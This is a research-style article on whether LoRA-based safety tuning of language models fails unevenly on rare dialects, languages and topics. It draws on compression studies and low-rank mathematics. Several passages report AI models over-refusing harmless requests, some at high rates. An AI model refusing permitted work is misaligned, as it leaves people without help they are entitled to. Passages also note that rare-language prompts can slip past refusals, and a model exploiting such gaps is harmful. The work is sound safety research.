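# Does parameter-efficient safety tuning fail unevenly on rare inputs?

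## What would it mean for safety tuning to fail unevenly?

Large language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared models at successive stages of training and found that pretrained models almost never refused requests before instruction tuning (training on prompts paired with example answers) and refused reliably after it. Safety tuning is further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

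Developers can tune a model for safety in two ways. Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model, usually billions of them. Parameter-efficient tuning changes or adds only a small set of weights and freezes the rest, most often through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The two often score about the same on average, but similar averages may hide a difference on rare inputs. Refusals taught through a small set of weights might hold in standard English on familiar topics but fail more easily in a minority dialect, in a language with little written text, or on a subject that the safety data barely covered. This concern comes from research on compressed networks, where deleting weights reduced accuracy on unusual examples but barely changed average accuracy. No published study appears to have measured refusal while varying the tuning method, the size of the update and the rarity of the input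 together, so the evidence is indirect for now.

### How models learn to refuse

The simpler approach is supervised training on refusals. Developers collect harmful prompts, attach a refusal to each, mix these pairs with ordinary prompts and helpful answers, and train the model to reproduce the answers. In the notation of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training minimises −E[Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)] over the combined data, where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the target answer, and π is the probability that the model assigns to that token given everything before it. The formula treats refusals like any other answer. Fairly little data is enough. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and found that 500 to 1,000 made the models substantially less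 harmful. Some current recipes use even less data. The one in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) has 80 harmful prompts, which share eight short refusals, and 80 harmless prompts with ordinary answers. Both experiments used a form of LoRA.

Preference training works from comparisons between answers. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes the older method. Annotators wrote prompts likely to draw out unsafe behaviour and picked the safest of several responses. The developers then trained a reward model to score answers based on those choices, and used reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards high scores. A common newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. LoRA removes the need for a separate copy, because switching off the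 added weights recovers the original model. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses this arrangement. Results vary considerably. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that training towards human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate, while refusals generated by the model itself did not. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a DPO run on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that separated chosen from rejected answers perfectly in training but left the model's freely generated answers to harmful requests unchanged. Checking whether safety training worked therefore requires counting refusals, even when the training metrics look good.

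### What LoRA trains

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W alone and adding the product of two thin trainable matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r caps the number of independent directions in which the update can change W, and the constant α scales the update. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. After training, the developer can add the update to W, which lets the tuned model run at the same speed as the original, or keep A and B in a small separate file called an adapter.

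A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a typical size in a model with seven or eight billion weights, holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A hold 4096 × 8 each, for a total of 65,536 trained numbers, or about 0.4% of the matrix's size. Rank 4, which Bianchi and colleagues used, halves that count. B and A would hold as many numbers as W only at rank 2,048.

The formula also shows why safety tuning might fail on rare inputs. For a given x, the product Ax is a list of r numbers, and the update affects the output only through that list. At rank 8, the effect of safety tuning at this matrix therefore depends on just eight numbers. Suppose a harmful request in Tamil produces an x for which all eight are close to zero. The matrix then handles the request almost exactly as it did before safety tuning. Full fine-tuning doesn't have this limit. But this is only an argument about what could happen, and it is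 weak on its own. A model has dozens of layers with several adapted matrices in each, full fine-tuning may produce updates that are nearly as limited in practice, and eight numbers may be enough for a decision as simple as whether to refuse.

Other parameter-efficient methods restrict the update differently from LoRA. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu et al., 2019) describes bottleneck adapters, small layers added inside the frozen network that reduce its activations to fewer dimensions, apply a nonlinear function and expand them again. The adapters add about 0.5 to 8% of the original number of parameters. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam et al., 2022) describes IA³, which trains only vectors that rescale certain activations in each layer. For one model with three billion parameters, these vectors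 make up about 0.02% of the total, according to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023). *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced prompt tuning, which leaves the whole network unchanged and trains a few vectors placed in front of the input, as few as 20,480 numbers for a model with 11 billion parameters.

Memory is the main reason developers choose such methods. Full fine-tuning has to store the weights plus gradients and optimiser values for every weight. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters, or 128 GB for a model of eight billion. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The other reason is that developers can serve many adapters with one copy of the base model in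 memory, and current inference software can run requests for different adapters in the same batch, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* notes. Adapters also reduce storage. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take about 354 GB, against 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

Most parameter-efficient tuning in practice uses LoRA. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, collected 49,982 adapter configurations from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and 48,007 of them used LoRA. These include adapters for every purpose, so the count is little evidence of how often developers use LoRA for safety tuning. LoRA's popularity does explain why most of the relevant experiments study it.

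### Three kinds of rare input

A rare input belongs to a type that is scarce in the training data. The term covers at least three situations, which may have different causes.

Unusual topics and contexts are the broadest kind of rare input. *Llama 2* calls safety "inherently a long-tail problem", meaning that a small number of very specific cases cause the trouble. Some of those cases are unusual only because nobody collected enough examples. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts of ten existing safety test sets into 44 topics and found that prompts about self-harm were less than a third as common as prompts about fraud. Context can also be rare when the topic is familiar. For example, someone can make the same request as a question ("How do I break into a house?") or as an instruction ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Bianchi and colleagues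 trained some models on harmful requests phrased as questions and others on much the same requests phrased as instructions. The models that had seen only questions complied more often with harmful instructions.

A request in African American English or Singaporean English shares most of its vocabulary with standard English, which is well covered in the training data, so a model will probably interpret it correctly. But the model's safety data may contain no dialect at all. In low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data, the model may also fail to identify a request as harmful because it interprets the language poorly. Xie and colleagues rewrote their 440 harmful prompts in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and translations into languages such as Tamil and Malayalam. Across more than 50 models, they found inconsistent refusal of prompts in low-resource languages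 and uncommon dialects.

An input can be rare in pretraining, in the safety data, or in both. French is plentiful in pretraining but absent from an English-only safety set, while a harmful request in Zulu is likely to be rare in both. A language can also be rare only in pretraining, if a developer translates thousands of safety examples into it. When an input is rare in pretraining, both tuning methods start from a model that understands it poorly, and a few thousand refusals are unlikely to fix that under either method. When it is common in pretraining and rare only in the safety data, the model already understands it, and the open question is whether refusal training carries over to it. This case seems the better place to look for an effect of the tuning method, because fewer other things can cause a failure.

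### The group gap and the difference in gaps

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines. The group gap is the refusal rate on common harmful prompts minus the rate on equivalent rare ones. To isolate the effect of LoRA, one can calculate the difference in gaps, which is the group gap after LoRA tuning minus the group gap after full fine-tuning.

An invented example shows how the two measures come apart:

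| Tuning method | Refusal rate, common harmful prompts | Refusal rate, rare harmful prompts | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| LoRA | 90% | 55% | 35 points |

Of the LoRA model's 35-point gap, 30 points also appear under full fine-tuning, so they must come from something the two models share, whether the pretraining, the safety data, or the difficulty of the prompts. Only the remaining 5 points can be attributed to LoRA. A study that tested only the LoRA model would report the full 35 points, and a reader might attribute them all to LoRA.

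A poor refusal rate on rare inputs therefore does not settle the question, however poor it is. Most published results on dialects and languages, including the survey by Xie and colleagues, come from finished models with no twin tuned by the other method, so they show that a gap exists but not what causes it. The twin also needs the same base model, safety data and later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that a later round of preference training on ordinary chat data removed roughly 7 to 9 points of the refusal that supervised tuning had added, which is more than the whole effect in the example.

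With a five-point gap, the LoRA model complies with 45% of rare harmful prompts and the fully tuned model with 40%, so the LoRA model gives an eighth more harmful answers to these prompts. If rare prompts make up 2% of a test set, this gap barely changes the overall scores, which are 89.3% for the LoRA model and 89.4% for the fully tuned model.

LoRA could also be worse than full fine-tuning without being more uneven. If it had refused 80% of common prompts and 50% of rare ones, its gap would be 30 points, the same as for full fine-tuning. Users of rare dialects would be 10 points worse off than under full fine-tuning, but so would everyone else. That would count against LoRA in general, but it wouldn't support the idea that LoRA fails first on rare inputs.

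The definition calls for equivalent prompts, which are easy to produce for languages and dialects because the rare prompt can be a translation or rewording of the common one. A prompt on a rare topic has no such equivalent on a common topic. Models also treat topics differently for reasons unrelated to rarity. For example, Xie and colleagues found only one model that consistently refused to give legal advice, presumably because most developers see no harm in it. Using the difference in gaps helps because a policy built into the shared safety data affects both models and largely cancels out.

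Scoring methods can also miscount refusals. Xie and colleagues count an answer as compliance only if it contains substantial help with the harmful request, and count everything else as refusal. A garbled reply in Malayalam therefore counts as a refusal, so a model can look safe in a language because it writes that language poorly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) detects refusals of harmless prompts by searching for stock phrases, which can undercount refusals when a model declines politely in words that are not on the list.

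### Why over-refusal has to be measured too

A model that refuses every prompt has a group gap of zero but is useless, and trained models can come close to this. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on making refusal more selective, used rank-32 LoRA to train six models as a comparison. Each run used about 700 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and no harmless examples. Across five categories of harm, the models refused 93 to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6 to 99.2% of harmless ones. A test with only harmful prompts would make these models look very safe and even-handed. The over-refusal probably comes more from the one-sided data than from LoRA, and full fine-tuning on the same examples might well cause it too.

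Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, and milder forms of it are common. In experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing weeds. The measured rate depends heavily on the test prompts. *Llama 2* reports that a model trained on all the safety data falsely refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but a much higher share of 210 borderline prompts.

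Over-refusal can also be uneven. A LoRA-tuned model might refuse 90% of harmful prompts in standard English and 88% in a dialect, but also refuse 5% of harmless prompts in standard English and 40% in the dialect. Such a model would have learned to treat the dialect itself as a warning sign. The 2-point gap on harmful prompts would look excellent, yet dialect speakers would get a much worse product. A fair comparison therefore needs four refusal rates for each tuning method: harmful and harmless prompts, each in common and rare form.

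Refusal rates on harmless prompts also show whether two models are at comparable settings. In another experiment in *C-ΔΘ*, the researchers computed a weight change with LoRA and added it to a model at several strengths. On health topics, going from strength 1.0 to 1.5 raised refusal of harmful prompts from 47.2% to 89.0% and refusal of harmless ones from 4.2% to 40.2%. If one laboratory had used strength 1.0 and another 1.5, the second model would have looked far safer even though the method was the same. The same can happen between LoRA and full fine-tuning if one run trains the model more strongly to refuse, so the paper's advice to report both rates at matched operating points applies here too.

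## What do compressed models forget first?

Compression reduces the memory and computation a trained network needs. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16 or 32. The concern about rare inputs goes back to Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), who asked in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* whether the small loss in average accuracy is spread evenly across inputs.

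The researchers worked with image classifiers, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. During training, they removed the weights with the smallest absolute values until 30, 50, 70 or 90% were gone. Two networks that start from different random weights disagree about some images even without pruning, so comparing one pruned network with one unpruned network would show little about the effect of pruning. They therefore trained 30 networks in every setting.

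For each class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They then compared this difference in pruned and unpruned networks using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two sets of measurements differ by more than chance would explain. A class counted as changed if the p-value was 0.05 or lower. Because of the subtraction, a class did not count if its accuracy fell only as much as overall accuracy did.

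| Setting | Accuracy | Classes changed | Images changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

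The last column counts "pruning identified exemplars", which are images for which the most common prediction among the 30 compressed networks differs from the most common prediction among the 30 uncompressed ones. Finding these images doesn't require correct labels.

At 90% pruning, average accuracy fell by four points, but accuracy in nearly two thirds of the classes changed by significantly more or less than that. Some classes gained relative to the rest, though the average loss was much larger than the average gain, so the losses were more concentrated.

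The results for light compression are weaker than they look. With 1,000 classes and a threshold of 0.05, about 50 classes would appear to change by chance, so 68 is not many. Storing weights in 16 bits barely alters a network, yet 2,019 images changed when this was done, more than under 30% pruning. Most of those changes presumably come from ordinary differences between separately trained sets of networks. At 50% pruning and above, the class counts show clearly uneven damage.

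Hooker and colleagues also compare quantization with pruning. At the same average accuracy of 76.46%, fixed-point quantization changed 119 classes and pruning changed 68. They conclude that quantization does less uneven harm because they compare it with 90% pruning, which changed 637 classes but also lost far more accuracy.

The difficulty of the task seems to matter too. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, 90% pruning significantly affected two classes and 70% pruning affected none. The researchers suspect that the pruned network still had enough weights for such a simple task. Pruning also reduced accuracy more under unfamiliar conditions. On ImageNet photographs with added speckled "impulse" noise, 90% pruning lowered accuracy from 42.23% to 25.29%. On photographs with altered brightness, it lowered accuracy only from 69.49% to 64.12%.

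### Rare, hard and mislabelled examples

Hooker and colleagues describe the affected images as part of the "long-tail of less frequent instances". ImageNet is poorly suited to showing this because its classes are roughly equal in size, so a class that lost accuracy was not a rare class. An image can still be unusual within its class, so the researchers asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected.

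| Description | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Classes that are hard to tell apart | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blurred or otherwise corrupted | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Abstract depictions are the closest to rare inputs, but they make up a small part of the affected images. Most of the affected images seem to be ambiguous. A photograph of a desk may show a screen, a mouse and a keyboard but have only one correct label, and a rock crab looks much like a fiddler crab regardless of how many crabs are in the training data. Unpruned networks also did badly on these images, classifying 39.81% correctly, compared with 76.75% for the whole test set.

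The distinction matters because more data helps with some of these problems and not with others. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) tried to separate rare examples from mislabelled ones. They built training sets in which 60% of the images were typical, 20% were atypical and 20% had randomly shuffled labels. In one version, the typical images appeared twice and the atypical ones once. They then tracked the probability the network gave each image's assigned label. Under plain training, the atypical and mislabelled images both received low probabilities, so that score could not distinguish them. When the researchers added flipped and cropped versions of the images, the atypical ones rose in the ranking by probability, while the mislabelled ones mostly stayed at the bottom.

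A harmful request in a minority dialect is rare in the safety data, but the right response is usually clear, so it is more like the atypical images than the mislabelled ones. A borderline request, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, is hard in any dialect. The ImageNet results are mostly evidence about hard cases like this.

### Classes and groups with few examples

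A better test of rarity needs classes of very different sizes. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, used chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The largest X-ray class had 44,625 training images and the smallest had 88. They used four methods to prune up to 95% of the weights from two kinds of network. They then recorded how much pruning it took for each class to lose a fifth of its average precision, a score that rewards finding true cases without raising false alarms. Rarer conditions generally lost that fifth after less pruning, and they had lost more at 95%. The pattern appeared with all four methods.

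The severity of the damage varied greatly with the pruning method. Random pruning quickly damaged every class, while SNIP, which keeps the weights with the most influence on the training loss, did the least harm and sometimes improved individual classes at low to moderate pruning. Part of SNIP's advantage may come from training order, because the researchers trained the networks after SNIP pruning but did no further training after random pruning or after removing the smallest weights. Khalid and colleagues hypothesize that a network learns common diseases in many overlapping ways and rare ones through fewer pathways, so removing weights is more likely to disrupt its recognition of rare diseases. The experiment doesn't rule out that some of the rare conditions are just harder to see.

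The pattern is less clear for social groups. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the false positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the network labels blond, rose in relative terms by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. The researchers link this disparity to the scarcity of blond men in the training images.

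The absolute numbers weaken that reading. The false positive rate for men began at 0.93%, so an increase of half brings it to about 1.4%. These errors also affect men who are not blond, who are common in the data. Errors on blond men are false negatives, where the network misses blond hair. The false negative rate rose from 62.65% to about 68% for men and from 19.09% to about 27% for women, so accuracy fell more for blond women, the larger group. The unpruned networks already misclassified most blond men, so accuracy on them had less room to fall. The overall error rate rose by almost the same relative amount for men (24.49%) and women (24.67%).

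The difference is clearer for age. Total errors rose by 35.84% for older people, who appear in roughly a quarter of the images, and by 20.64% for younger people. Attributes rare in the training data were also over-represented among the images that pruning affected. But *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) found that moderate pruning need not increase bias and that disparities appear at high levels of pruning. According to the same paper, some CelebA labels are unreliable. People find "pointy nose" hard to judge, and the usual crop often cuts off the neckties that the network is supposed to detect.

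Pruning sometimes helped translation models. In *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) pruned models that translate from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German. They trained the models on religious magazines and, in one set of experiments, used the same 200,000 sentences for each language. Removing up to 80% of the weights left at least 95% of the original BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When they removed 90% or more, scores fell more sharply on randomly chosen sentences than on a test set of very common ones.

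Ahia and colleagues explain this through memorisation. In German, a 90% pruned model scored 24.93 on training sentences with uncommon words, while the unpruned model scored 62.04. The score fell even further on training sentences with common words, from 78.91 to 28.58, so the pruned model had memorised less of both kinds of training sentence. On new, randomly chosen sentences with uncommon words, it did slightly better than the unpruned model, scoring 23.08 against 22.35.

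When training data were limited, the pruned models also translated unfamiliar kinds of text, such as software documentation, better than the unpruned models did. For German, this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained on almost ten times as much text. Human raters showed no clear preference between the pruned and unpruned models' translations. Rare details in a small, specialised training set may be quirks that don't apply elsewhere, and a model can benefit from not learning them.

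### Why some groups lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, give a mathematical account of unequal losses. Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For a group a, let R(a) be the increase in that group's average loss after pruning, and let Δ be the pruned weights minus the original weights. Then:

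R(a) ≤ ‖gₐ‖ · ‖Δ‖ + ½ · λ(Hₐ) · ‖Δ‖² + smaller terms

The gradient gₐ lists how steeply the group's loss rises or falls as each weight changes, and ‖gₐ‖ is its length. The Hessian Hₐ is a table of second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change. Its largest eigenvalue, λ(Hₐ), measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. The size of the weight change, ‖Δ‖, is the same for every group, so pruning can raise the loss more for a group with a longer gradient or a more sharply curved loss.

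Small groups tend to have longer gradients at the end of training. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training images show group A and 100 show group B. At a minimum, the gradient of the overall loss is zero, so 900 times A's average gradient and 100 times B's must cancel out. B's average gradient is therefore nine times as long as A's, unless both are zero. The final weights are a compromise that fits A better, and moving them against B's gradient would still lower B's loss.

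The curvature term depends partly on how certain the model is. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, the relevant quantity is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. A small change in the weights can flip an undecided prediction but will rarely reverse a confident one. Curvature also grows with the model's errors.

Tran and colleagues tested this on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with networks that predict ethnicity. White people made up 42% of the images, and accuracy on them held steady or rose as pruning increased. The category "Others" made up 7%. It had lower accuracy and larger gradients from the start, and its accuracy dropped drastically with pruning.

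Similar evidence links uncertainty to changed answers in language models. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them on questions about social groups. Answers that the original model was unsure of were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. On a dataset where the models were almost certain of every answer, fewer than 1% changed. Training models to be less certain before quantizing them led to more changed answers, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the changes.

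The inequality has limits as an explanation. It gives only a maximum, so a group with a large gradient can lose very little if pruning happens to move the weights in a harmless direction. It also relies on an approximation that works best for small changes, and removing 90% of a network's weights is a large change. In one of the paper's experiments, a small network predicted ethnicity and the researchers compared results across age groups. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 17.9 points at 30% pruning to 13.4 points at 90%.

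The account also doesn't apply only to rare groups. A common but difficult group can also have a large gradient and many uncertain predictions, which fits the ambiguous images in the ImageNet study. The inequality isn't specific to pruning, so it could in principle apply to the weight changes that LoRA makes.

Tran and colleagues used their analysis to design a remedy that trains the network to keep each group's loss close to the overall loss. In the age experiment, the remedy reduced the difference between groups at 90% pruning from 13.4 to 5 points, but overall accuracy also fell, from 55.9% to 47.2%.

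### What quantization does to different languages

Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested five language models on translation between English and 55 other languages. They scored the output with COMET, a model trained to rate translations. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model compressed with one common 4-bit method lost 0.3 points when translating from French and 1.5 from Japanese, but 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam. At 2 bits, a Qwen model of the same size lost about 2 points when translating into French or Japanese and 17 into Bengali or Malayalam.

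Larger models lost much less quality. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost at most 0.4 points in Bengali under any of four 4-bit methods. The languages the models handled worst did not always lose the most. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen model gained a point in Zulu under one 4-bit method, probably because its Zulu was already too poor to get much worse. Marie and Fujita warn that COMET scores are not comparable across languages, so a 17-point loss in Bengali does not mean eight times as much damage as a 2-point loss in French.

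Small models at low precision show the largest differences. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, quantized models with fewer than four billion parameters to 3 bits and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The increase was two to four times larger in other languages than in English. Thomas then trained a small rank-2 LoRA correction for each language. For languages in non-Latin scripts, the corrections reversed 70 to 83% of the perplexity increase but recovered only 17 to 28% of the lost accuracy on a knowledge test.

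*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that English lost at most 5.4% on a multiple-choice test, while low-resource languages and some non-Latin scripts lost far more. One four-billion-parameter model scored 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba, where guessing would give 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer. The paper also reports that plentiful training text did not protect a language from damage, which counts against rarity as the only explanation.

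*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (Borgersen and Goodwin, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Borgersen and Goodwin quantized a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it in English and Norwegian. Their method uses a sample text to decide which weights need the most precision. They tried samples in English, Norwegian and Malayalam, and the choice of language made no significant difference to the results.

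This result is narrower than the title suggests. The significance tests compared one sample language with another, and did not cover whether quantization harmed Norwegian more than English. Damage was also less likely because the model was large and Norwegian uses the Latin alphabet and is fairly close to English. Automatic tests may also miss much of the harm. In earlier work by Marchisio and colleagues, which Borgersen and Goodwin cite, multilingual scores generally fell by less than 3% on automatic tests but by 13.1% on average when people rated the answers.

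The sample text does seem to matter in other settings. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared samples in English, several other languages and a multilingual mix, and found the lowest perplexity with the mix. Marie and Fujita found that using Bengali sample text helped Bengali translation at 2 bits but made almost no difference at 4 bits. Some of the unevenness therefore comes from the developers' choice of sample text, which they can change without using more bits.

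### Speakers, social groups and safety

A compressed speech recognition system can make fewer errors on average but more for one group. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from the part of a speech system that processes audio, then retrained the small component that passes the result to a language model. With two of 32 layers removed, the share of words the system got wrong fell from 21.6% to 21.1% overall but rose from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers. No other group had a significant increase.

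With eight layers removed, the difference in error rates between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. The ratio hardly changed, from 1.99 to 1.92, because error rates rose sharply for both groups. Pruning to that depth therefore widened the gap in percentage points but not as a ratio. On another English dataset, error rates for speakers with Indian and South Asian accents also rose further above those for American speakers in percentage points, while the ratio stayed about the same. Overall accuracy on that dataset worsened noticeably as soon as pruning began.

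The study used a single random seed, so differences as small as the one after two layers may not reappear after retraining. It also did not measure how common each group was in the training data. Its results concern the group the system served worst, which may not have been the rarest. Adding LoRA lowered the error rate for every group but increased the ratio between Black and Asian speakers' error rates. The study did not include full fine-tuning for comparison, so it is unknown how the gaps would differ between the two methods.

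Studies find that compression changes social bias in language models, but not in a consistent direction. In the experiments by Hua and colleagues, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Bias fell by as much as 14.1% for some groups and rose by as much as 18.6% for others, and the groups affected each way varied unpredictably between model families. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that quantization generally does not amplify stereotypes across subgroups, although individual models vary. For pruning, *Less Is More?* (2025) found that removing more weights could make summaries of people's opinions less fair even when their quality held up. The choice of pruning method mattered more than the sample text, and human judges considered one method's summaries fairer than those from competing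 methods.

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, come closest to addressing refusal. They quantized three models with seven or eight billion parameters and tested their safety in English, Korean and Arabic. Safety declined, especially outside English. Their fairness results are mixed, although they conclude that quantization consistently makes models less fair. On one stereotype test, all five quantization methods improved the Qwen model's score. The earlier safety studies they review also disagree, and some found that moderate quantization made models harder to trick into harmful answers.

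Their remedy keeps the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and stores the rest at 4. To find those weights, they square the gradient of a safety or fairness loss with respect to each weight and subtract a similar score for general ability. The remedy reduced the damage, which suggests that quantization had disturbed weights that the safety behaviour depended on. Korean and Arabic are not low-resource languages, however. The larger decline in those languages could come from safety training that was mostly in English, even if the models understood both well.

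## Does the compression result carry over to low-rank updates?

Pruning removes part of what a network has already learned, so the network can lose abilities it used to have. LoRA keeps the old weights but limits what training can add to them, which means the model can fail to learn a new behavior. If LoRA safety tuning fails in Tamil, the model's knowledge of Tamil is largely intact, whereas pruning may damage both its ability to refuse requests in Tamil and its knowledge of the language.

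The pruning results could still carry over in part. Training normally minimises average loss, so a group that contributes little to the average has little influence on how a model uses its limited capacity. This applies whether the limit is on the number of weights or on the rank of an update. A small linear example shows when a rank limit would hurt a rare group and when it wouldn't.

### Two groups and one direction

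Take a single weight matrix. Suppose that 95% of harmful prompts reach it as the vector e₁ and the other 5%, in a rare dialect, reach it as e₂. To make the model refuse, the matrix's output has to change by u₁ for the common prompts and by u₂ for the rare ones. All four vectors have length 1, e₁ is perpendicular to e₂, and u₁ is perpendicular to u₂. If ΔW is the update, the average squared error is:

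L(ΔW) = 0.95 ‖ΔWe₁ − u₁‖² + 0.05 ‖ΔWe₂ − u₂‖²

With no update, the error is 1 for both groups. The matrix u₁e₁ᵀ maps e₁ to u₁ and any vector perpendicular to e₁ to zero. Adding u₂e₂ᵀ gives a rank-2 update that corrects both groups exactly.

A rank-1 update can change outputs along only one line. The best choice is u₁e₁ᵀ, which removes 95% of the average error and none of the rare group's error. This follows from the Eckart–Young theorem, by which the best rank-r approximation of a matrix keeps the r largest singular values (the strengths of the separate directions in which the matrix acts) and drops the rest. Once each group is weighted by its frequency, the squared singular values here are 0.95 and 0.05, so a rank-1 update keeps the common correction and drops the rare one.

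The best rank-1 update would correct the larger group fully and the smaller group not at all, even if they made up 51% and 49% of prompts and needed equally long corrections. A group's weight in the average is its frequency times the squared length of the correction it needs. If the rare prompts needed a correction five times as long, their weight would be 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, more than the common group's 0.95, and the update would correct them instead.

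Perpendicular corrections are the worst case. If u₁ and u₂ were fairly similar, with a cosine of 0.8 between them, the best rank-1 update would remove about two thirds of the rare group's error and nearly all of the common group's. If both groups needed the same correction, the rank-1 update u₁(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ would correct both completely. The rank therefore has to match the number of distinct corrections, however many groups there are. A hundred languages could share a rank-1 update if refusing required the same change in all of them, while two topics in standard English could need rank 2.

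*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case with artificial data. One feature was enough to classify the majority group, but each of K minority groups needed its own direction. The researchers identified the directions in which a trained classifier's low-confidence errors were concentrated, then trained a correction limited to a chosen number of those directions. With one minority group, a rank-1 correction restored accuracy on the worst-served group. With more minority groups, accuracy levelled off only once the rank reached K.

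When the researchers instead chose the directions with the most overall variation in the data, accuracy on the worst-served group didn't improve at any rank. Those directions mostly reflected the majority group and irrelevant noise. Ordinary LoRA training falls between these two procedures because it responds to errors but weights them by how often they occur.

When training emphasised errors, a rank-limited correction to a classifier's final layer gave better accuracy for the worst-served group than retraining the whole layer did, on five real datasets. That group's accuracy was 90.1% against 82.0% on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and 75.3% against 56.4% on chest X-rays. Changing only the final layer differs considerably from using LoRA inside a language model, but the result shows that a rank limit does not necessarily hurt small groups.

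Researchers in data compression have studied the same mathematics for longer. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data with the r directions that minimise the average squared error. *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018) showed that it can serve one population worse than another of the same size. A group can lose out because it is varied as well as because it is small. Suppose that half of the inputs share one direction and the other half are spread evenly over ten, with a different correction for each direction. The shared direction carries 50% of the error and each of the ten carries only 5%, so a rank-1 update goes entirely to the first half.

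*Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) measures neglect as regret, which is a group's error minus the lowest error that a rank-r summary made for that group alone could reach. In the two-group example, the rare group's regret is 1 because a rank-1 update trained only on its prompts would correct them completely. A group that needs many directions of its own could have a large error but little regret, because any rank-1 update would leave its error large. Regret could be measured the same way for adapters, with a separate adapter trained for each group as the baseline.

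### Short training can look like low rank

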